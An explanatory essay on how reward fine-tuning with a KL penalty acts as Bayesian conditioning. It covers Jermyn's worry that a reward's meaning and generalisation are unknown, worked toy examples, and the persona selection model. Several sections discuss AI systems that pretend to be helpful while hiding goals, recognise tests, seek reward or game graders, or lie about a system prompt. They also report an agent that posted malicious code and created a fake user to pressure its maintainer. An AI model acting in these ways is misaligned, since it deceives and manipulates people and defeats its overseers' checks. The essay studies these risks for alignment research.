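# What a reward teaches a language model: the unclear meaning of learned conditionals and the risk it poses for alignment

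## How a reward changes what a language model writes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible text. Developers first train it to predict existing writing, much of it from the internet, which produces a base model. They then usually turn the base model into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, either on example answers or on scores for the texts it produces. The scores come from a reward function, which may be a fixed rule or a second trained model, and training adjusts the language model to raise its average score.

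Under some assumptions, training on a reward amounts to conditioning. The model ends up with the probabilities it would have had if it had learned that some texts were more likely than it had estimated. In his August 2022 essay *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning*, Adam Jermyn pointed out a difficulty with this. Developers choose the reward, but they may not know what the resulting condition implies for texts the reward never scored, so they may not know how the model will behave on new inputs. Most of the arithmetic behind conditioning fits into an example with three texts.

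### Conditions and prompts

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text x, written π(x), is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. To generate text, a program repeatedly draws the next token according to the model's probabilities.

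Conditioning means keeping only the texts that meet some condition and rescaling their probabilities so that they again sum to one. For example, suppose a toy model can write only three texts: a complaint (probability 0.6), a plain report (0.3) and a cheerful note (0.1). Conditioning on "not a complaint" removes the complaint and leaves 0.4 of the probability. Dividing by 0.4 gives the report 0.75 and the note 0.25, so the report is still three times as likely as the note. This strict kind of conditioning never changes the odds between two texts that both meet the condition.

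Prompting is a narrow case of the same operation, in which the condition fixes particular tokens. If a user types "Mary had a little", the model continues the text as documents that begin with those four words would. Prompting takes little compute and is fairly easy to understand.

Many conditions, such as "people will rate this text as positive", do not have that form. Positive texts share no token at any fixed position, so no choice of fixed tokens picks out all of them and nothing else. A user could begin with "Here is a cheerful story", but this selects only texts that open with that sentence. Some of those are parodies or stories that end badly, and nearly all cheerful writing opens some other way.

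Jermyn gave two more examples, text that never involves violence and text that contains a valid chess game. A reader objected that a prompt announcing a chess game produces chess games fairly well. Jermyn dropped the chess example and made the more careful claim that fine-tuning can make a model's text meet some conditions that prompting alone, without filtering the output, cannot. With filtering, anyone who can check a condition can meet it by sampling texts and discarding the failures, but if one text in a thousand passes, each success takes a thousand samples on average.

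The boundary also depends on the training text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes a method in which developers score documents before the first stage of training and attach a marker for "good" to those that score well. The marker is then a token that developers can include in a prompt. If a base model was trained on unmarked text, they need another way to state the condition, such as a reward.

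### Training on human judgements

The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and an early experiment with it used almost exactly the condition above. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way.

First, the language model wrote four continuations of each passage, and paid labellers picked the best. A reward model was then trained on 5,000 of these choices. It gives each text x a number, r(x), and the predicted chance that people prefer text a to text b is 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Finally, the language model wrote new continuations, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make the high-scoring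 ones more probable.

On 1,024 new passages, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. In one example from the paper, visitors walk up to the counter of a police station. The officer smiles in all three of the fine-tuned model's continuations and in none of the original model's.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if a model is trained on the score alone, the surest way to maximise its average score is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. In the toy example, the model would write only the cheerful note. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. When the reward is learned, the model may also find texts that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)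 gives as the reason for the usual remedy.

The remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ),

where the sum runs over all texts. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours texts that π₀ finds improbable. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this quantity, where β is a positive number that sets the price of departure.

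In the book experiment, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at about 10. With natural logarithms, this means a typical continuation was some 22,000 times as probable under the new model as under the old one, an average factor of about 1.5 per token over its 24 tokens. The labellers judged only style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. So what the fine-tuned model wrote depended on the starting model as well as the reward.

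### The distribution that training aims at

One can work out exactly which model does best under this combined objective. Call the objective J:

J(π) = Σ π(x) · [ r(x) − β · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ].

The reward r(x) is the same number as β · log exp(r(x)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / [ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ] ).

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over texts. It is never negative, but it need not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all texts, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:

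π∗(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Substituting this back gives

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π∗) + β · log Z.

The term β · log Z does not depend on π, so training cannot change it. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π∗. Maximising reward minus penalty is therefore the same as minimising the divergence, and π∗ is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula by calculus and notes that it also holds when the score comes from an automatic check of correctness instead of human preferences. Practical training algorithms, however, only approximate the optimum.

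Korbak and colleagues recognised the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the result. Here the starting model π₀ is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) acts as the likelihood. The match is exact in some cases. For example, if r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that readers find x inoffensive, and β is 1, then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and π∗ is the starting model conditioned on "readers find this inoffensive". Most rewards don't correspond to an event like this, so Fan uses the term "pseudo-likelihood".

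Suppose that, of the three texts, the complaint gets a reward of 0, the report 1 and the note 2. With β = 1, the likelihood factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to about 2.15. Dividing each product by that sum gives the fourth column of the table.

| Text | Prior | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
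| Report | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | below 0.001 |
| Note | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | above 0.999 |

At β = 1 the note has the highest reward but is still not the most likely text, because its initial probability was so low. The mixture in the table is the best available compromise between reward and penalty. Its average reward is 1.06 and its penalty is 0.30, for a net of 0.77. Leaving the model unchanged gives a net of 0.5. Writing the note every time gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a net of −0.30.

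Halving β squares every likelihood factor, as if two independent witnesses had given the same evidence. As β goes towards zero, the evidence overwhelms the prior and all the probability moves to the highest-scoring text, which is the collapse the penalty is meant to prevent. If several texts tie for the top score, they share the probability in proportion to their priors.

A text with a prior probability of zero stays at zero for every value of β. For example, a fourth text with prior 0 and reward 100 would have a new probability of zero times a huge number, which is zero. The penalty has the same effect, because giving any positive probability to a text that has zero probability under π₀ makes the divergence infinite.

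### Which conditions a reward can state

A strict condition is the simplest to express as a reward. A reward can forbid curse words by giving every clean text 0 and every text with a curse a penalty so large that the text's likelihood factor is practically zero. The clean texts keep their relative odds, as the report and the note did above.

Jermyn showed that a reward can also reproduce the effect of any prompt. Suppose the prompt fixes certain positions in the text to certain tokens, and the reward is λ times the number of those positions where the text has the right token. Each match then multiplies a text's probability by exp(λ/β). If λ/β is 10, missing one required token lowers a text's odds relative to a complete match by a factor of about 22,000. As λ grows, the probability of an incomplete match approaches zero, while complete matches keep their relative odds, so the model's distribution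 approaches the one the prompt would have produced.

In principle, a reward can turn the starting model into any target distribution p that gives no probability to texts the starting model rules out. The reward r(x) = β · log(p(x)/π₀(x)) does this, because the exponential undoes the logarithm and π₀ cancels, leaving p as the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this construction and describes the reward as a correction to the starting model's densities, positive where the starting model gives a text too little weight and negative where it gives too much. To make the three toy texts equally likely at β = 1, the rewards would be about −0.59, 0.11 and 1.20.

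If a reward can produce nearly any distribution, then calling fine-tuning "conditioning" rules out very little about the resulting model. The reward specifies corrections to the distribution without giving a reason for them, which is the starting point for Jermyn's worry about what the condition means.

It is also easy to write a reward that expresses a different condition from the one intended. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) asked which reward expresses "this text is good", where "good" means that people would prefer the text to a chosen reference text. By the formula with β = 1, that reward is the logarithm of the probability that the text is good. The reward model in ordinary RLHF produces something else. If one text beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, conditioning on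 "good" should favour the second by a factor of about 1.01. The raw reward favours it by a factor of about 10, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between the texts.

The discrepancy matters more when developers add up several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For example, one text might beat its reference 90% of the time on both qualities, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two texts tie when the raw rewards are added. Adding the log-probabilities instead gives the balanced text a joint probability 1.8 times as high, and this sum corresponds to the condition "helpful and harmless" if the two judgements are independent given the text. Both schemes rank texts identically on each quality alone, so the condition also depends on the scale of the reward, which a ranking does not determine.

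Some conditions are easy to state but very hard to train a model to meet. Jermyn's example is a text that opens with the factorisation of a large composite number. The reward is easy to program, since a computer can multiply the factors and compare the result with the number. But reinforcement learning raises the probability of good texts that the model has produced, and a model that cannot factor the number will almost never produce one. If it did so by luck once in a billion texts, a run of two million samples, the number in the experiment with book passages, would have about one chance in 500 of containing a success. Until one appears, every sample earns the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. A condition therefore suits fine-tuning when, like cheerfulness, it is easy to check and not too rare in what the model already writes, or in what it writes after a helpful prompt.

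## The argument that a reward's meaning is unknown, and that this is dangerous

Jermyn reasons that fine-tuning with a KL penalty is a Bayesian update, so every reward function describes some condition. A conditional is the distribution a model has after learning that such a condition holds. Developers can write the condition out in full, but "we may not understand at a deeper level what this conditional means". Without that understanding, they cannot say how the conditional generalises, that is, how the model will behave on inputs unlike those in its training. Jermyn raises this worry in fewer than 200 words near the end of his essay, which he introduces as "some notes" and which reports no experiments.

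Jermyn's example is a reward for positive sentiment, much like the one Ziegler and colleagues used on GPT-2. In effect, training on it gives the model evidence that positive text is more common than its earlier data suggested. Jermyn offers two explanations the model could adopt. People might be kinder than the data implied, or the law might prohibit recording gloomy texts. Each is a latent hypothesis, an unstated supposition about the writer or the world that would explain the text.

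The two hypotheses explain the cheerful text equally well, but they have different implications for other subjects. If the world is kinder, strangers help each other more often, so stories about such help should become more probable. If the text comes from a country that suppresses gloomy writing, social trust is probably low, so the same stories should become less probable. The developers wanted only cheerful prose, but the reward could also have shifted how the model represents human relations, in either direction.

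Prompts pose a milder form of the same problem, because people have a fair idea of which documents contain a given few words. Jermyn says we "sort of understand" what prompts do. A reward is harder to interpret because it changes the frequency of whole classes of text, and a class of text could be more common than expected for many reasons.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) later spelled out the picture of language models that this example relies on. In that account, a model predicts text using hidden states, which represent facts about the world that the text may not mention. It also has to model the "camera", the whole process that turns the world into training data, from people writing and websites publishing to developers collecting and filtering. Given an observation, the model infers the hidden states most likely to have produced it. For example,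 if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday.

In these terms, kinder people would be a change in the world, and legal restrictions would be a change in the camera. The reward scores only texts, so it cannot distinguish between these changes. Hubinger and colleagues note that conditioning in general has a similar limit. A developer can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, since a thief could have taken it and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens.

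A model's inferences also depend on what it already knows. In the paper's example, a model observes Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wants to go home to his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. So even if developers found out how one model had interpreted a reward, a later model with more knowledge might interpret the same reward differently.

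### Which rewards have a clear meaning

Some rewards correspond to a simple condition. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that predicts camera images and earns 1 if the frame contains a cat and 0 otherwise. Maximising this reward is equivalent to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. With a KL penalty the match is approximate, but it is very close when the penalty's weight, β, is small. Even here, a poster of a cat might satisfy the condition without a cat being in the room.

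Their next case is a reward based on people's ratings of how beautiful the images are. The model might adopt the condition "the world is more beautiful than the training data suggested". It might instead learn the tastes of those particular raters, or predict the pictures that someone who wants their approval would make. All three could earn equally high rewards.

The most important case for alignment is a reward for helpfulness. Hubinger and colleagues list "This is a very helpful AI", "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" and "The following text is helpful" as conditions that would all fit good performance. The first two describe the author of a document, and the third describes the document itself. Several conditions will usually fit the same rewarded outputs, so Hubinger and colleagues do not think choosing a better target removes the problem. They consider it critical to know what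 world the model is predicting, and call for more work on which rewards lead to which conditionals.

All of this assumes that a fine-tuned model still predicts text under some condition. They call this assumption the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and treat it as uncertain.

### What it would mean to understand a conditional

Jermyn does not say what understanding "at a deeper level" would involve. The phrase could mean at least four kinds of understanding, and the formula for the optimum provides only one of them.

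For a model that has reached the optimum, the formula specifies exactly which outputs become likelier on the training prompts. Its terms refer only to texts, their scores and the penalty weight, not to any reason why cheerful texts should be common.

Knowing the latent hypothesis means knowing what explains the model's reweighting of texts. For example, the model may in effect be predicting text from a world where people are kinder, or from one where unkind text is censored. The same reweighting is compatible with both.

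Knowing the computation means knowing what happens inside the network. Two networks could assign identical probabilities to every training text while one represents a society with censors and the other has only learned to avoid gloomy words, and may contain no latent hypothesis.

Last, a developer might want to know how the model behaves on inputs it has never seen. The danger lies in this behaviour, and the other kinds of knowledge matter mainly because they help predict it. If a model predicts everything from one coherent picture of the world, its latent hypothesis is a good guide to its behaviour on new inputs. A complete account of the computation would determine that behaviour, although working it out for a given input might take as much effort as running the model. Developers can also learn a lot from testing a model without knowing its hypothesis or mechanisms, just as drivers can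 know how their cars handle on ice without knowing the physics of tyres.

Jermyn infers that because we don't know what the conditional means, we don't know how it generalises. This inference is sound if understanding the conditional's meaning is the main way to predict how it generalises, but it is weaker where someone can test this by running the model.

### Prompts outside the training set

Korbak and colleagues credit the Bayesian view with separating the problem of defining the target distribution from that of getting the model to approximate it. Solving both might seem to leave nothing unknown about the model's outputs, because a formula that covers every text also covers stories about strangers.

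The gap appears when the model answers prompts. Write D(s) for the probability that training uses prompt s, and π(y|s) for the probability that the model answers s with text y. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ D(s) · Σ π(y|s) · [ r(s,y) − β · log( π(y|s) / π₀(y|s) ) ],

where the outer sum runs over prompts and the inner one over answers. The rearrangement that worked for a single distribution works for each prompt separately and gives

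J(π) = −β · Σ D(s) · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π∗(·|s) ) + a constant.

The model does best by matching π∗ on every prompt that training uses. If training never uses a prompt, D(s) is zero, so the prompt's term in the objective is zero whatever the model does. The KL penalty does not constrain the model on these prompts, because it is also weighted by D(s). The model can therefore move arbitrarily far from the starting model on them without changing the objective.

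For example, suppose every training prompt is the opening of a passage from a novel, and a user later asks for a newspaper report about a train that broke down overnight. One model might write the report as the starting model would have. Another might make it cheerful. A third might write it as if a censor would read it, leaving out the passengers' complaints. If all three match π∗ on the novel prompts, they get exactly the same score on the training objective.

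When several rules fit the rewards equally well, the network and the way it learns determine which one the model picks up. The same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so an adjustment made for novels also changes newspaper reports, in a way that depends on how the network represents the two. Hubinger and colleagues make a parallel point about the first stage of training. They write that if we know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, it could show "arbitrary behavior off-distribution", and that we need some theory of what the model is doing before we can use it safely.

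This is normal in machine learning. Hardly any prompt from a real user matches a training prompt word for word, so D(s) is zero for almost everything people ask, yet fine-tuned models answer most of it sensibly. Although the algebra shows that a good score guarantees nothing about new prompts, it doesn't follow that anything will go wrong on them.

### An example with three worlds

A small invented example shows how the same training can push two nearly identical models in opposite directions. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three possible worlds. Half of all texts are positive in the ordinary world, compared with nine-tenths in both the kind world and the censored world. The worlds also differ in how a story about two strangers turns out, as the table shows.

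| World | Prior | Chance a text is positive | Chance the strangers help each other | Probability after ten positive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Kind | 0.019 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Censored | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

We can treat fine-tuning as ten positive texts, all from the same world. Each text is 1.8 times as probable in the kind or censored world as in the ordinary one, so all ten together are about 357 times as probable. The odds on the ordinary world fall from 49 to 1 in favour to about 7 to 1 against, and most of the probability it loses goes to the kind world. Averaged over the worlds, the chance that the strangers help each other rises from about 0.31 to 0.54.

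A second model could differ only in having the two small priors swapped, with 0.001 for the kind world and 0.019 for the censored one. After the same ten texts, the censored world has a probability of 0.84, and the chance of a helping story falls from about 0.30 to 0.15. The rate of positive text rises from 0.51 to about 0.85 in both models, so a developer who watched only the training score could not tell them apart.

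Further training on the same reward would not help, because every positive text is equally probable in the kind world and the censored world, and so leaves the odds between them at 19 to 1. With unlimited positive texts, the first model's helping rate would approach 0.575 and the second's 0.125. Developers could not easily have seen the difference before fine-tuning, when the helping rates were 0.3055 and 0.2965. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 20,000 stories from each model, compared with about ten from each after fine-tuning.

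The example depends on the model treating the rewarded texts as reports from one world. The model might instead learn to write cheerfully on the training prompts without changing its picture of the world, in which case the helping rate would stay the same.

The result also depends on which hypotheses are included. We can add a more mundane one, that the world is ordinary but the training texts come from a website that prints only cheerful pieces. We give it a prior of 0.1, taken from the ordinary-world hypothesis. Under it, a positive text has the same 0.9 chance, and a helping story elsewhere has the ordinary 0.3 chance. After ten positive texts, this hypothesis has a probability of 0.82. The helping rate then moves only from 0.31 to 0.34 in the first model and from 0.30 to 0.27 in the second, even though positive text is slightly more common, at 0.89, than without the added hypothesis.

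So a reward has wide side effects only if the model has no narrow, plausible explanation for the rewarded texts. In Jermyn's sentiment case, such explanations seem easy to find. Many real writers and websites are relentlessly upbeat, and a national censorship law seems far-fetched by comparison. His example shows that a reward can be ambiguous, but it is weak evidence that a model would learn the strange reading. Later experiments on narrow training give more direct evidence on that question.

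### How an unknown reading could do harm

A model that wrote too few stories about helpful strangers would be a nuisance at worst. Jermyn says the ambiguity "seems really dangerous" because behaviour could differ greatly from what the developers intended, but he does not describe how this would cause harm.

Suppose a model scores well throughout training, so its developers release it. Its answers fit both the intended reading of the reward and an unintended one, and the model has learned the unintended one. Most users notice nothing, because the two readings call for the same response to nearly everything people ask. Eventually the model receives inputs for which they call for different responses, and on some of these a wrong action does serious or permanent damage. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an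 AI system could successfully go rogue if it were disposed to.

The readings of the helpfulness reward fit this story much better than those of the sentiment reward. A helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful will both fix a spreadsheet when asked. If either one later runs a company's servers with nobody checking its work, the helpful AI will keep helping, but the other may stop pretending and pursue the goal it had been hiding.

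The danger Jermyn describes could arise even if the reward is well chosen and the people who rate the answers make no mistakes. This makes the argument distinctive, but it also makes the probability of the danger hard to estimate. The danger arises only if the model learns an unintended reading of the reward and that reading conflicts with the intended one in high-stakes situations. The existence of several readings does not imply either condition, and Jermyn does not estimate how likely either is.

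As in the three-worlds example, the prior matters here, specifically how much weight a base model gives to AI systems that only pretend to help. Hubinger and colleagues take the possibility of such pretense seriously enough to advise against training a model to act as an AI at all, since it will then predict what an AI would do. They would rather have it predict humans, but developers of chat assistants have mostly trained their models to act as AIs.

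### Wrong rewards and graders that models can fool

Someone could accept all of this and still think it a distraction from the simpler problem that the reward itself is often wrong. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now heads the Alignment Research Center, emphasized this problem in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score but does not teach it to really help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

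Christiano took his example from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site while pursuing its assigned task. When the code's maintainer resisted, the agent created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable.

This objection is strong, as the arithmetic of the three worlds shows. When a grader is sound, "do what the developers intend" and "do what scores well" predict the same rewarded answers, so training leaves the odds between them unchanged. A flawed grader moves the odds towards the wrong reading. Suppose cheating earns the top score on certain tasks, and a model aiming at the score gives the top-scoring answer 90% of the time, while a model aiming at the intended result gives it 30% of the time. Each such task triples the odds in favour of aiming at the score. Ten of them multiply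 the odds by about 59,000, enough to overturn almost any reasonable prior. Developers who know their grader is easy to fool should probably fix it before they worry about subtler ambiguities.

Fixing it does not settle which reading the model has learned, though. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would score highly and acting on that. A program that steers a boat in circles because this happens to earn points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader and so is not seeking reward. In the opposite case, a model notices that it could rig its code to pass the tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and writes a legitimate solution instead. It behaves as the designers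 wanted, but for the wrong reason, because it is seeking reward.

A perfect grader would give that model full marks. The model has in effect learned the condition "this answer will score highly", much as a model trained on the beauty reward might learn the raters' own tastes. It would behave differently from a model that simply does the task only when it expects no grader, or expects one that rewards something else. So the problem Christiano describes overlaps with Jermyn's. Aiming at the score is one of the lessons a reward can teach, and a bad grader makes it more likely but isn't necessary for it. The incident with the false user doesn't on its own show why the agent behaved as it did. The agent may have been aiming at a score, or it may have learned some other lesson about how far to go to finish a task.

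According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and improving graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that this won't be enough. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

### Whether tests would reveal the reading

Developers test models before release, and a sceptic may say that these tests would expose a wrong reading. In the three-worlds example, ten stories from each model would be enough to tell a helping rate of 0.54 from one of 0.15. Correcting the wrong reading would also take little data. A story in which strangers help each other is six times as probable in the kind world as in the censored one, so adding two such stories to the training data would change the odds from 19 to 1 for the censored world to nearly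 2 to 1 against it.

Both the test and the remedy require someone to think of asking about strangers. That question has no obvious connection with cheerful prose, so a developer who has not imagined the censorship reading has no particular reason to try it. Broad testing includes some such questions by luck, but some misbehaviour still goes undetected in ordinary tests.

The sceptic's argument is weaker for an AI that pretends to be helpful. A model that has taken on the censored world has no reason to behave differently during a test, so its stories will reveal this, but a pretender has a strong reason to pass. If a helpful model and a pretender would each pass 99% of tests, even a thousand passes would not change the odds of which one is being tested. Such a pretender would have to recognise tests or behave well whenever a test is possible. Christiano said in another of the Toronto lectures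 that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

It is also hard to test a model on dangerous inputs safely. In a safe test, an AI that tries to go rogue will fail, so the situation is not a dangerous input in Carlsmith's sense. If the attempt could succeed, developers who run the test take the risk they meant to measure. They can build convincing imitations of dangerous inputs, but they then rely on the model being unable to tell the difference.

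The tests also cover only today's models. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, takes a similar view in a podcast hosted by Tom Reed and recorded in June 2026. Irving thinks the leading companies' combination of methods could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will, and he expects a "phase shift" once models pass human intelligence. All existing experiments used models below that level in important respects, so they provide the least evidence about the systems that would be hardest to correct.

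Testing therefore resolves much of Jermyn's worry for ordinary readings of a reward, but rather little of it for readings that give the model a reason to hide. Most of the disagreement about danger is over how likely the second kind of reading is.

### Models with a limited job

Soon after Jermyn published his essay, a reader proposed in the comments that a model should count as aligned if it does what it was fine-tuned to do within a certain scope, and that its behaviour outside that scope should not matter. Each fine-tuned model would handle the situations it was suited to. For unfamiliar situations, developers would train new specialised models whose scopes overlapped with those of the old ones, and the models would work together on the cases they shared. Together the models could cover a large range of situations without any one of them having to generalise very far.

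Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, defends a related claim about much more powerful systems. He disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argues that an AI with quite alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If he is right, developers need not find out everything a model has learned from a reward.

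For many uses this seems right. A company that fine-tunes a model to sort invoices, gives it only invoices and checks a sample of the results can ignore what the model believes about human kindness. The argument from danger applies only to inputs on which the different readings imply different behavior, and this company can keep most of those inputs away from the model.

A general assistant has no such boundary, because its users may ask about anything and increasingly let it act for them. The inputs that matter for a very capable system include the dangerous ones, so limiting the requirement to inputs that matter doesn't remove the hardest cases. The comment also requires the chosen scope to be a conservative estimate of how far the fine-tuning generalises. Tests can supply that estimate for invoices, but making it for a system with unrestricted access to a company's servers would take much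 of the knowledge that Jermyn said was missing.

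## The view that fine-tuning selects characters and worlds the model already knew

According to the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the most hopeful account of reward training, a fine-tuned model still predicts text, and the reward has only changed which text it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible but uncertain. They worry that training could instead produce an agent that works to get high reward.

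The hypothesis matters a lot for safety. If it is true, developers can look for a condition whose predictions they would trust, such as "a careful human researcher wrote this", and then design a reward that produces it. Nothing in the model would work against their choice. If RLHF has instead produced an agent with its own objective, a different reward may change how the agent earns its score, but developers have no reason to expect the agent to give up that objective, which it may also hide. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a problem for every method that relies on RLHF.

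Even a pure predictor can be dangerous. They point out that nobody should trust a person who is trying their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, and the same applies to a model that predicts one. If the hypothesis is right, safety depends on which condition the reward has produced, which makes Jermyn's question more pressing.

### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that the condition is mostly about a character. They work at Anthropic and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

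The account begins with pre-training, which produces a base model. Much of the training text comes from people who want things and talk to each other, so predicting it well requires modeling what they know and want. In one example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to track both characters' aims and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate in this way "personas", which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

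Developers then present the model with a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and have it write the Assistant's lines. A base model can already do this passably if the prompt includes some sample conversations. Fine-tuning refines the model's representation of the Assistant. Before fine-tuning, the Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative, each with some probability. Each training example raises the probability of the characters who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the others. Several characters remain possible after fine-tuning, so the conversation can shift the probabilities further.

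This view gives a rule for predicting what a training example will teach. Given an example that trains a model to answer input x with output y, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character.

For example, suppose developers want the Assistant not to reveal its system prompt, which is the set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation. When a user asks about it, the Assistant could claim not to know, or it could decline to share it. Both replies keep the secret, and a reward that checked only for leaks would score them equally. But only the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to produce an Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

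Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose an honest character would give the false reply 5% of the time and a habitual liar 50% of the time. Each false reply in the training data then multiplies the odds that the character is the liar by ten. If the liar starts with a probability of 1%, two such replies make the two characters about equally likely, if each reply counts as separate evidence.

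The persona view therefore implies a fairly definite answer to Jermyn's question. A reward imposes roughly the condition that "the Assistant is the sort of character who gives answers like these". People have a lifetime of practice judging character from behaviour, so developers can reason about this condition without studying the network.

The view also makes the strange readings of Jermyn's sentiment reward less likely. A cheerful passage from a book could be evidence about its author, its publisher or the whole world. In a chat, however, the reward scores one speaker's lines, so a cheerful answer is mainly evidence that this speaker is cheerful. There's little need to suppose that humanity has become kinder or that the law forbids gloom.

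Some odd behaviour supports the idea that pre-training fills in what fine-tuning leaves open. One Claude model, while managing sales from a vending machine, promised to bring a customer's goods itself and claimed to have on a navy blazer with a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning so that it mentioned not revealing a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's fine-tuning rewarded this. A model that knew the Assistant was an AI and had to supply a secret goal would naturally take one from stories about AIs.

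### Where the rule gives no answer

The rule distinguishes between characters only if they would answer differently. If a helpful AI and one that is only pretending to be helpful give the same answers, the rule can't separate them. Their relative odds then come from pre-training, which includes plenty of fiction about treacherous machines.

This is why Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories and other descriptions of admirable AIs to the training text. They cite work by Tice and colleagues, who found that a larger share of pre-training text about badly behaved AIs produced a worse-behaved assistant, and a larger share about well-behaved AIs produced a better-behaved one. Developers can therefore change the relative odds of two readings that the reward does not distinguish. Nobody knows how large a change is needed, or what the odds are in a given model.

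The rule is also easier to apply once the result is known. Someone who writes insecure code might be malicious, careless or badly taught. Marks and colleagues use the malicious reading to explain emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad example. If the fine-tuned models had only become careless, the persona view could have explained that too. We can use the view to identify which characters should become more probable, but to forecast how much more, we would need to know the probabilities the network gave them before fine-tuning.

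### Fine-tuning as evidence about everything

A stronger claim, which Marks and colleagues write as "fine-tuning = conditioning", extends the same reasoning beyond the Assistant. Given an input, a base model implicitly assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the hidden context, including who wrote the text. Fine-tuning the model to answer with y raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted y, much as Bayes' rule would. The fine-tuned model still only predicts text, using the revised probabilities.

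This is close to the picture behind Jermyn's argument, in which a rewarded text is evidence for a latent hypothesis. The persona selection model is a weaker claim, under which fine-tuning can also teach skills that no character in the training text had, such as the special syntax that Claude uses to call other programs. The language model then learns that the Assistant knows this syntax. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether something other than the Assistant's character affects what the system does. They judge the stronger claim, that a fine-tuned model must still be essentially a predictive model, "somewhat too strong" for the evidence.

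### Why training would reuse characters

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to draw on. Programs that began with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves. Marks and colleagues therefore need a reason to expect fine-tuning a language model to work differently.

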